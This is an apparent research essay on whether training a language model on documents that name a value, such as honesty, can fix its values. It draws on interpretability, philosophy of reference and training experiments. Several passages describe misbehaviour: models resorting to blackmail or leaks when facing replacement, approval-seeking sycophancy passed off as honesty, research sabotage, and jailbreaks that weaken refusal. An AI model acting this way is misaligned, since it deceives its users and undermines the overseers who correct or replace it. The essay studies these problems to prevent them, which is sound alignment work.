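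The researchers compared activations at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the model replies. A few formatting markers separate these points, and when the researchers removed them, models refused far fewer harmful requests. The activations at the two points differed in what they resembled when the model handled a request wrongly. If the model accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations just before the reply resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern, so the first position seems to encode whether a request is harmful and the second whether the model will refuse it.

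From these activations, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which are patterns they could add to a model's activations to steer it. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap.

Since adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, the researchers needed a test that would distinguish the two. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No", so this question distinguishes the two directions. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No". Adding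 the refusal direction also produced "No", presumably because it makes words of refusal more likely whatever the question, so the bomb question alone does not distinguish the directions.

The same work gives a reason to worry about control, because a model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still help with it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed the models' internal judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal, also weakened the refusal signal without reversing that judgement.

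Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar separation in a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, where the cosine was 0.16. To test how much of a model's moral knowledge affects its refusals, Reblitz-Richardson also swapped activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3, an open model, first in full and then only in the part that carries moral content. The partial swap reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on its refusals, and a single direction for harm could account for all of that 24%. With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain. The result differed in Llama-3.1, where the partial swap reproduced 79% of the effect on judgements and 85% of the effect on refusals.

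OLMo-3 thus has a broad moral representation, most of which seems to have little influence on whether it refuses. Its developers taught it to refuse mainly through examples and reward, so the result is not evidence against training on documents in particular. An advocate of training on documents could even cite it as a case where behavioural training taught a model to rely on a narrow cue. But the result shows that a developer cannot assume that a distinct representation controls behaviour, and the difference between OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 suggests that whether it does varies from model to model.

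Harmfulness and refusal are also easier to tell apart than honesty and approval, because refusal is something the model does, while approval is another concept. The closest evidence on honesty comes from *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), which studied sycophancy in the sense of abandoning a correct answer. The researchers asked two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions and then expressed polite doubt about the answers. They used probes to find a direction for sycophancy. In Gemma, they compared it with a direction that earlier research had linked to truthful answers, and the two pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of −0.22. Pushing Gemma towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning correct ones. Pushing it away from sycophancy reduced the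 share of correct answers it abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4%, and the same method reduced Llama's share from 51.7% to 25%.

For comparison, Genadi and colleagues instructed the models to stay truthful. The share of Gemma's first answers that were correct rose from 52.4% to 62.8%, but it abandoned correct answers just as often as before. Llama's rate of abandoning correct answers fell to 37.5%. In Gemma, asking for truthfulness seems to have improved accuracy but not resistance to pressure, which is part of what people mean by truthfulness. An instruction in a prompt is not training, and much larger models may connect accuracy and resistance to pressure better. Giving in to a doubtful user is also not quite the same as tracking what a grader endorses, so the study only indirectly supports the claim that honesty and approval are distinct.

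There may be several approval-like variables. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, but the model's internal representations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. This is encouraging evidence that such variables are distinct, since different ones can evidently lie behind very similar replies, but it also means there are more alternatives to "honesty" to rule out. A value may itself be spread over several variables. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests this for harmfulness, whose direction can differ between categories of risk.

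### How far documents move the odds

If the network does treat documents as evidence about the assistant, how much they favour honesty over approval depends on their content. In the previous section's example, the odds of the value reading against the approval reading were 1 to 2 after twenty rewarded cases. Those odds were invented, but Byrnes gives a reason why approval might start ahead. An AI needs a model of other people's beliefs both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught, so honesty is not obviously the simpler goal. The AI may also learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid misleading people, since people react visibly when they notice a deception.

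The developer now adds documents in which the assistant tells the truth even when raters mark it down. Such documents fit an assistant that values honesty much better than one that seeks approval. If they are ten times likelier on the value reading, the new odds are

(1 / 2) × 10 = 5,

or 5 to 1, and the probability of the value reading rises from a third to five sixths. The raters' own scores could not have supplied this evidence.

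Documents that say only "the assistant is honest" may change nothing. If the assistant sought approval and usually got it, the people who approved of its replies would call it honest too. The sentence would then be equally likely whether the assistant was honest or sought approval, so the odds would stay at 1 to 2.

A document that calls an approval-seeker "honest" is false, as a defender of naming can point out, but the network learns from what people write, and people call many approval-seekers honest. In this example, the premise that the word picks out honesty means that the sentence is noticeably more likely if the assistant values honesty than if it seeks approval. How much more likely depends on how carefully writers used the word in the pretraining text and how well the network learned to recognise careful use. A badly chosen explanation could even lower the odds that the assistant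 values honesty. For example, "The assistant is honest because its developers want it to be" fits an approval-seeker rather well.

Developers usually train on documents before they give examples or rewards, when the stereotype reading is still plausible. An assistant modelled on the honest characters of fiction would also defy its raters, so suppose the documents are equally likely on the stereotype and value readings. The documents then change the probability of the value reading from 0.2 to about 0.31, of approval from 0.4 to about 0.06, and of the stereotype from 0.4 to about 0.63. Approval is nearly eliminated, and the stereotype becomes the most likely reading. The twenty cases, which included the excellent short story that deserved praise, then eliminate the stereotype and bring the value reading to five sixths, as before. The developer needs both kinds of training because each excludes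 a rival that the other doesn't.

Even if one document about the raters multiplies the odds by ten, each further document does not multiply them by ten again, because the documents are not independent given the reading. If they were, two would take the odds from 1:2 to 50:1, ten would take them to five billion to one, and a typical set of tens of thousands would seem to settle the question. But a developer writes one brief, and a language model turns it into 40,000 articles, memos and stories. After the first few, the rest are expected on either reading, so they barely change the odds.

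Write B for the brief, and suppose that the documents would not exist without it and that, given the brief, their contents do not depend on which reading is true. Then

P(d₁, …, dₙ | V) / P(d₁, …, dₙ | A) = [P(B | V) × P(d₁, …, dₙ | B)] / [P(B | A) × P(d₁, …, dₙ | B)] = P(B | V) / P(B | A).

The number of documents therefore doesn't affect the odds. If the brief is ten times more likely under the value reading, the whole set multiplies the odds of that reading by ten, whether it contains one document or 40,000. Similarly, someone who reads the same agency report in forty newspapers has little more evidence than someone who reads it in one. A second brief, perhaps about the investors' misleading chart, would raise the odds further, but by less than another factor of ten if a developer who commissioned the first would probably have commissioned the second too.

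Repetition can still help, because a network may need training on many wordings of a claim before it can act on it, as Berglund and colleagues' models did. More documents can therefore strengthen attribution, and perhaps control. Gradient descent may also treat each document as independent evidence despite their common origin, which would raise the odds well above 5 to 1. This overcounting would help a developer whose documents describe the assistant defying its raters, but not one whose documents say only that the assistant is honest, if each of those documents leaves the odds unchanged.

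## Whether a word can fix what it refers to

Documents about an honest assistant can make honesty more likely only if the network connects the word "honesty" with honesty. The word has to activate some internal variable, and that variable has to stand for honesty rather than for something that usually accompanies it. Researchers can partly study the link between word and variable with probes and steering. The link between variable and world is harder to study, and philosophers have disagreed for half a century about what creates such a link even in a person.

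### Putnam's swapped words

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, gives an argument that, if sound, shows that no quantity of text can make a word refer to one thing rather than another. In outline:

1. Write down everything a person believes or, more generously, the best theory that science could ever reach.
2. Suppose that an interpretation of the words counts as intended as long as it makes all these sentences true and fits everything people observe.
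3. If the sentences are consistent, some interpretation makes them true. (Gödel proved this for the kind of formal language Putnam has in mind.)
4. Given one such interpretation, a logician can build many others that assign different things to the same words.
5. All of them count as intended, so nothing settles what the words refer to.

Building the other interpretations takes only a consistent swap. Let I be an interpretation, and let π be any rearrangement that sends each thing in the world to exactly one thing. Under the new interpretation, a name n refers to π(I(n)), and a predicate F applies to π(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. Then "n is F" is true under the new interpretation exactly when

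π(I(n)) ∈ π(I(F)), which holds exactly when I(n) ∈ I(F),

so every sentence keeps its truth value. In Putnam's example, "cat" now refers to dogs and "dog" to cats, all the other words shift to compensate, and nobody's beliefs become false.

The same argument works for "honest". Suppose there are equal numbers of honest but unapproved replies and approved but dishonest ones. Then each reply in the first group can be paired with one in the second. Let π swap the two replies in each pair and leave everything else alone. "Honest" now refers to the approved replies, and "approved" refers to the honest ones. The sentence "some honest replies are not approved" is still true, because it now means that some approved replies are not honest.

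A developer will want to add a clarification, such as "by 'honest' we mean really honest, whatever the raters think". Philosophers similarly proposed that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replies that writing this down is "just adding more theory". The word "causes" also needs an interpretation, and the swap reinterprets it along with the rest. The same applies to "really" and "raters", and to the words in another 40,000 documents.

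Observation does little to fix what words refer to. Putnam grants that it settles how words like "red" apply to things people can observe. By analogy, a developer who shows the network a reply and labels it honest might settle how "honest" applies to that reply, but this leaves open how it applies to replies nobody has labelled. Looking inside the head doesn't help either, since the argument applies equally to a language in which the brain does its computing. It also applies to a network's internal variables, so finding one with a probe does not show what in the world it stands for.

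This is less alarming for a developer than it sounds, because swapping referents changes only the description of the network and leaves its weights and behaviour the same. An honest assistant and an approval-seeking one compute different things, and swapping referents can't create or remove that difference. The argument also applies to the developer's own words, so it gives no reason to think networks are worse than people at fixing what words refer to.

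A clarification can help only to the extent that the network has already learned what its words mean. "Genuinely honest" relies on the concept in dispute, whereas the words in "the vertical axis starts at zero" have few plausible alternative meanings.

Putnam blamed this problem on the assumption that people learn to use a language and then need something further to attach it to the world. He did not conclude that nobody can talk about cats. "We interpret our languages or nothing does", he wrote, and he proposed that understanding a sentence means mastering the procedures for verifying it. A network that can compare a status report with the test log could have some of that mastery. But this answer ties the meaning of "honest" to what speakers can verify, and developers most need the word to apply in cases that nobody can verify.

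### Plus, quus and "quonest"

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem closer to the developer's. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out, a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

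x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits both rules. The sceptic admits his suggestion is wild, but asks which fact about her makes it false.

She might cite her instructions, which were to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for the heaps she has dealt with so far. She might instead say that she was always disposed to answer 125. The sceptic has three replies. Her dispositions are finite, so they also fit a rule that differs from addition only for numbers too long for her to add in a lifetime. They include her mistakes, so if she regularly forgets to carry, they fit a rule that makes forgetting to carry correct. And they describe what she will answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" should determine what she ought to answer.

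"Honest" has counterparts of this kind. Call a reply "quonest" if someone involved in training could check it and it is honest, or if nobody could check it and it pleases the user. Suppose a woman asks whether her father would have lived if she had called the doctor a day sooner, and the assistant thinks he probably would have. A quonest assistant would tell her that the day made no difference. An honest one might answer gently or decline to guess, but it would not tell her that. Every reply that graders checked fits both concepts.

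Adding "the assistant is honest even when nobody can check" has the same problem as the marbles example. If the network takes "honest" to mean quonest, the new sentence means only that the assistant is quonest in such cases too, which is true. A document that narrates the conversation with the daughter in plain words does rule out this version of quonesty, but not others that differ from honesty in cases no document describes.

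Pretraining text does more to rule out this particular rival than a set of scores would. A novelist knows what her characters believe and can call one of them a liar even if nobody in the story could ever find out. The network has therefore seen people apply "honest" to many cases that no grader could check. In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider lists a reply with the same structure, that the woman intends to mean what others in her community mean, and others have already added 68 to 57. This helps with any sum that somebody has done, but the sceptic can still move the boundary to numbers that nobody has ever added.

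Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, also relies on the community. No fact about the woman alone makes her mean plus, but other speakers are entitled to say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough. This seems a sensible rule for when to credit a speaker with a meaning. But it gives a developer little help, because the people who compare an assistant's use of "honest" with their own are in effect its graders, and a quonest assistant would satisfy them too.

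### Lewis on eligible meanings

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts that truth alone cannot pick out an interpretation, and concludes that something else must. He also thinks the "more theory" reply fails. If a philosopher proposes a constraint C on reference, Lewis argues, an intended interpretation has to conform to C, not merely make a theory about C true. Training offers a close parallel. A developer could add the sentence "prefer simple concepts" to the documents, and the network might learn the wrong meaning for it. But if the training algorithm in fact finds simple concepts first, it does so whether or not any document mentions that preference.

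Lewis favours a constraint on the things referred to. Some classes follow real similarities and differences in nature, and others are a jumble. His example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Silver things make a better class than green things, and both are far better than most classes a logician could define. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making people's beliefs true with giving their words natural, or "eligible", referents.

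*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), also by Lewis, applies this to quus. Adding is not among the most natural properties, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so a person means addition by default. To mean quus, she has to do something positive, such as resolving to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow. The definition of "quonest" also contains an "or", so "honest" should mean honest rather than quonest by default, for the same reason.

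Applying this answer to a network would require more than Lewis claims. He offers a principle about which interpretation is correct, and he explicitly declines to present it as a psychological finding that minds tend towards natural properties. The developer needs a finding that gradient descent tends towards natural properties. If training produces a network that is honest where graders look and flattering elsewhere, its behaviour fits quonesty better than honesty, and the presumption in favour of honesty no longer holds. Networks do have tendencies, but these can be as hard to predict as those of the maze agents.

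Eligibility also helps less against the approval reading. "What these people approve of" contains no "or" and no exceptions. Honesty and approval can both be defined fairly briefly in terms of what people believe and want, and neither resembles an arbitrary grouping such as coffee and a sparrow. Lewis's principle can therefore rule out many gerrymandered rivals and still leave the approval reading, which is the most worrying one. Williams (2005) argues that the eligibility response has independent motivation but also severe limitations.

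### Borrowing a meaning from other people

An older view requires much less for a word to refer to something. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain a compound he abbreviates as XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. An Earthling and his double could have had all the same thoughts about what they called "water", yet the Earthling's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, so what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

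What a word refers to also depends on other speakers. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees are the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms because some people in his community can recognise them. He calls this the division of linguistic labour.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, extend this to networks. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's incompleteness proof. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he makes a false claim about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about him is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would not refer to anyone. A language model is like Luke in that its training text came from people whose use of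 the name leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

On this account, a network trained on human text needs neither a definition of honesty nor direct experience of it, but it does have to belong to the community of speakers, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, for Kripke, borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer to other speakers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds a similar condition in Putnam and treats it as controversial whether a model could have such intentions. A network might also belong to many communities at once. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make what its words refer to rather indeterminate, as happens on a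 smaller scale with people. For example, an accountant and a talent-show judge do not mean quite the same thing by "honest".

On a stricter account, what an internal state refers to depends partly on why the state exists. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports a proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière that the state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and must have acquired the function of doing so through a history of selection. A truth variable formed in pretraining might qualify, since it survives because it improves predictions by separating true statements from false ones. But later training is also a form of selection, and if reward preserves an honesty variable because the replies it produces win approval, then on this account the variable's function could shift towards carrying information about approval.

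Even if the generous account is right, it helps the developer less than it seems to, because the more easily a word refers, the less one can infer from its reference about what the speaker can recognise or will do. A gardener who cannot tell elms from beeches can promise to spare the elms, mean elms, and still cut them down. Similarly, a network could write "the assistant is honest", with "honest" referring to honesty by way of its history, while the variable that governs the assistant's replies tracks approval. The sentence would be meaningful but false, like Luke's about Peano.

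### Whether "good" works like "water"

Chemists eventually settled which liquid "water" refers to. In papers from the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that value words work differently. They were criticizing a form of moral realism which holds that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, much as H₂O regulates the use of "water".

Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" as people on Earth do, to guide action and to assess one another. In their example, a consequentialist theory describes the properties that regulate these words on Earth, so people's judgements ultimately follow the results of actions. On Moral Twin Earth, a theory of duties describes the regulating properties, because the inhabitants differ somewhat in temperament. Suppose that travellers from the two planets discuss whether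 to break a promise in order to help several strangers. If "right" worked like "water", they would find that they had been talking about different properties and had nothing left to argue about. Horgan and Timmons think it much more natural to say that the travellers disagree about what is right. If they are right, the causal history of a value word does not determine its reference.

A realist can answer that the travellers might disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different properties, just as two people who share no language can disagree about what to have for dinner. The example is still a problem for anyone who hopes that a network inherits the reference of "good" from its training text. It also lends some support to theories on which calling something good expresses approval of it. If one of those theories is true, a network that closely links "good" with approval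 has understood the word fairly well.

"Honest" falls between "water" and "good". It has a descriptive core, concerning belief and deception, but is also a term of praise. Suppose people on one planet call the investors' chart honest because every figure in it is correct, while people on the other call it dishonest. They partly disagree about how to treat investors and partly mean different things by "honest". Naming should therefore be more reliable for values with a large descriptive core than for "good" or "right", and more reliable still if the documents spell out that core.

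### Wanting gold and wanting what jewellers call gold

Someone who defers to others about what a word refers to may want the thing itself, or may only want something that others will call by that word. As Putnam notes, most people want a gold wedding ring to be gold and not just to look it, although few can test the metal. If a buyer takes a jeweller's word for it and later learns that the jeweller lied, he will want his money back, because he wanted gold and relied on the jeweller only to identify it. Another buyer wants a ring that jewellers will call gold, perhaps because he means to sell it. He might even pay a jeweller to lie, since the lie would give him what he wants.

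An assistant that wants to be honest can treat its developers' verdicts as evidence of what is honest, and it has a reason to point out a verdict it thinks is mistaken. An assistant that wants to do whatever its developers call honest has no reason to care whether a verdict is mistaken. It can get what it wants by changing its conduct or by changing what the developers say about that conduct. Both assistants may say they value honesty if someone asks.

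Pretraining presumably leaves a network with variables for both what is honest and what people call honest, but the second is more directly connected to the word "honest". Knowing what a writer would call honest, including where the writer is wrong, helps predict whether that word comes next. A developer who relies on the word alone may therefore evoke the second variable.

### The pointers problem

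Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that a similar problem makes human values hard to convey by any method. He models a person as choosing actions that maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility function u. The variables X belong to the person's own model of the world, and most are latent, meaning she infers them but never observes them directly. For example, she sees smiling faces, but she values people's happiness, including that of people she will never meet.

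Suppose an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so she ranks it no lower. If the AI learns from her rankings, it may conclude that she minds atrocities only when they reach the news. It has learned her estimate of each world's value, when she wanted it to learn the actual value under her utility function. Telling it to use the actual value doesn't fully solve this, because her utility function takes inputs that exist only in her model of the world. If she values the happiness of ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that input. The AI can adopt her model and inherit its errors, or keep its own more accurate model and have no clear way to apply her utility function. The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the task of finding what in the world, or in another mind's model,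 corresponds to her latent variables.

In the comments, one reader argued that an AI with a good command of English could find the matching variables if people described their concepts to it. He separated this from a second difficulty, which he suggested calling the motivation problem. In his example, a long conversation with an alien about human happiness ends in complete mutual understanding, unlike the attempt with Herd's alien, but the alien might still not care whether anyone is happy. He doubted that this problem had much in common with the puzzle about ghosts.

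Wentworth replied that even if the AI's model contains a matching variable, people have to know which variable it is, or have some other way of pointing to it, before they can build a training signal on it. He agreed that getting an AI to follow a specification is a separate problem. The pointers problem is to specify what people mean well enough that an AI that followed the specification would do what they want.

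The reader had also objected that whether a pointer is adequate depends on the alien. One might obey any command it understood, another might need rewards, and a third might need surgery on its neurons. Wentworth thinks the same problem arises in all three cases. The command has to cover everything the alien would not guess, the rewards have to favour the right thing in every respect that matters, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. In terms of the four premises, he is describing the difficulty of naming, and the example of the indifferent alien shows that control is also required.

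Another reader questioned what it means for an AI to understand a person's words. It could mean that the AI's concepts pick out the same things in the world as hers, or that the AI is very good at predicting how she will react to words and using them to produce particular reactions. Getting better at prediction might lead an AI to share her concepts, but that needs an argument. Language models plainly have a great deal of predictive skill, but the naming premise assumes shared concepts.

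### What a name adds to a training signal

Most of these difficulties would remain if developers used scores or demonstrations instead of words, so they give no reason to prefer reward to naming. Scores and demonstrations are as consistent with quonesty as documents are, and a learner needs some bias towards natural concepts to generalise correctly from any of them. Putnam's swap applies equally to every signal. The indifferent alien also has a counterpart in reward training, since a model can learn exactly what its graders want and produce it only while it is rewarded for doing so.

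When training statements name a value, the word carries associations from all its past uses. People have used "honest", for example, to flatter friends, sell cars and excuse insults. Training on a developer's scores has a different problem, which is that the scores include the developer's own errors. Documents can narrow the word's meaning by describing cases, but they then depend less on the name and more on the descriptions.

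Because of the same history, a developer can use a name to ask for something she could not recognise, which is the distinctive advantage of naming. If she cannot tell elms from beeches, she cannot reliably reward a robot for planting elms, but she can ask it for "elms" as long as it already knows the difference and her instructions engage that knowledge. She would still need a botanist to find out whether it had planted beeches instead, and on some questions nobody can do that kind of check.

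## Experiments in which a stated reason decides between values

Researchers don't need a specialist to judge the results if they study values whose consequences anyone can see. For example, a price list shows whether a model that is supposed to like affordable things chooses them. In the clearest experiment of this kind so far, Li and colleagues trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same behaviour, then trained both on identical demonstrations. The models learned different values because the documents had given them different reasons.

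### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

The demonstrations were chat transcripts in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The cheeses it favoured are affordable, and people also associate them with American culture. A model could therefore learn from the transcripts to favour affordable things, American things, or only those cheeses.

Li and colleagues wrote two versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. One version attributed the model's cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other to a fondness for American things. They generated a set of synthetic documents from each version and trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

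The tests covered topics that were absent from the transcripts. The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds and report the averages.

Both copies were trained on the same transcripts, so the transcripts cannot explain the difference. Each transcript was equally likely on either reading, so by Bayes' rule it left the odds unchanged. The documents supplied the evidence that the transcripts lacked, as they should if the argument for training on statements is correct.

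Documents alone worked less well. Li and colleagues gave some models the documents and then general instruction data with no cheese in it, and these models moved less towards the value in their documents than the models that had both. An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose that after the affordability documents, the network still gives a probability of 0.9 to an assistant with no particular taste in cheese. Such an assistant would pick the favoured cheese half the time, and the other assistants in the table would pick it with probability 0.95. Ten transcripts then have this effect:

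| What the assistant is like | Probability after the documents | Probability after ten transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Has no particular taste in cheese | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Likes these cheeses because they are affordable | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Likes these cheeses because they are American | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likes these cheeses and has no further reason | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The documents made affordability eight times as probable as America, and the transcripts do not change that ratio. But the transcripts show an assistant with exactly the tastes that the documents describe, which makes it much more likely that the documents are about this assistant. If real training works at all like this, the documents name the value, and the demonstrations provide much of the evidence that it belongs to this assistant. Baines and colleagues, who later stress-tested the method, drew from it the practical lesson that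 documents should tie concrete behaviours to the value behind them.

### Earlier tests of the same idea

The cheese experiment has a forerunner that predates chat assistants. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents in simulated rooms with several objects and rewarded them for picking the odd one out. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the reward left open which feature mattered, just as it left open whether the CoinRun agent should pursue the coin or the end of the level. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

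Agents trained on reward alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also had to predict sentences about the objects and their own choices, and these sentences mentioned only one of the three features. In the test rooms, where the sentences were absent, these agents followed that feature more than 85% of the time, even though the reward in training was no more linked to it than to the other two.

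The agents had no prior knowledge of language, so they had to learn in the rooms what the word for a texture meant. The three kinds of uniqueness always coincided, but particular colours and textures appeared in new combinations from one episode to the next, so an agent could predict the word for a texture only by attending to texture. Learning to predict text changed what the agents' behaviour depended on, which is good evidence for something like the control premise. The experiment doesn't test whether a word can activate a concept that a network already has.

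Two comparisons in the same work are relevant to training on documents. Predicting sentences drawn at random from other rooms didn't help the agents, so the extra prediction task was not enough by itself. Giving the agents the sentences as input, instead of making them predict the sentences, didn't help either.

In 2023, *Tell, don't show* tested a harder case, in which statements contradicted what the examples suggested. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples in which an assistant gave advice about broken objects but refused to give any about ailing body parts. The examples suggested that the model should also refuse questions about body parts that didn't appear in them. Meinke and Evans added statements, in 200 phrasings, that it should answer questions about certain of these missing body parts.

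The statements had a small effect. They raised the log-odds of an answer beginning "Sure" rather than "Sorry" by 0.58 (95% confidence interval ±0.36). That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance of answering to just under 2% (Meinke and Evans give the second figure as 3%).

An obvious suspicion is that the model had only learned to associate words that appeared together. Meinke and Evans checked this with a task about teachers. In the examples, about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. The statements claimed the opposite for a few countries that the examples left out. The researchers then removed the shared words in several ways, and in the largest model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

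| Version of the test | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Statements and test both name the country | 0.52 |
| Test names the country's capital instead | 0.31 |
| Statements name only the country's largest cities | 0.22 |
| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.35 |

The effect shrank by a third to three fifths. Some shrinkage would be expected even from a careful reader, because a statement about the teachers of Milan is weaker evidence about Italy than a statement about Italy itself. Word matching therefore explains at most part of the result. The effect grew very little between the smallest model and one several hundred times its size, which is more discouraging for anyone who hoped to teach values this way.

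Three years later, Li and colleagues' documents had a much larger influence. Their text was more varied, but their task was also different. The medical examples opposed the statements, whereas the cheese transcripts were neutral between affordability and America. A modest influence can decide between two readings that fit the examples equally well and still have almost no effect when the examples oppose it.

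### Reasons for not resorting to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried documents on agentic misalignment, a problem closer to what developers worry about. In these tests, a model working on its own as a company's email agent learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It then has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage equanimity about being replaced.

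The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or emails, so they were very different from the tests. After training on both documents and demonstrations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither kind of training alone reduced the rates nearly as much. Training without documents, on demonstrations in which the assistant reasoned about the spec before replying, left the rates at 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B.

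With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given rate, and Qwen3 needed between 10 and 60 times fewer. The advantage over demonstrations with written reasoning disappeared when Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations towards 80,000, as Qwen3's rate came near zero with or without documents. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference, so it is unclear whether the documents taught the model something that many demonstrations could not, or the same thing with fewer demonstrations.

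Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 compare actions and reasons more directly. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios that resembled their tests and tempted the assistant to do something unethical to achieve its goal. They then collected about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right action in a situation similar to those in the tests.

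They next generated new replies under extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in these transcripts too, but was more likely to discuss why. The best version of the instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

In a third dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant itself faces no temptation. The assistant gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios. Most of the benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was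 19%.

The stated reasons may not have caused these results, because the instructions and the rewriting could have improved the replies in other ways, and a well-explained answer is usually better overall. These datasets also consist of demonstrations that contain statements, so they do not isolate the effect of the statements.

The experiments with documents come closer to isolating the effect of a stated reason. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories described a character's motives as well as its actions, and adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure which qualities of the stories mattered, and think that any set of stories about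 kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

The gains lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller Claude model in environments that reward harmless behaviour, and the versions first trained on documents stayed ahead of the others. This reward encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. Training that rewards contrary behaviour is a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

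They also considered that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it, and so recite the text perfectly while acting as before. Their evidence against this is that, across many experimental models, those that recalled more facts from the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values and resorted to blackmail less. They conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing" the content. But the models differed in how much text they had trained on, and more text could improve recall and conduct separately, so the correlation does not show that the recalled facts guided the conduct.

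Attribution also seemed incomplete. The gap between models' answers about Claude and their answers about themselves persisted after high-quality demonstrations, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct evidently depended in part on the name.

### Whether the claim matters or only the topic

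Documents about an AI's good character might help simply because they often mention deception, oversight and harm. Training on frequent mentions of these topics could make the model more alert to them, regardless of the claims in the documents about them.

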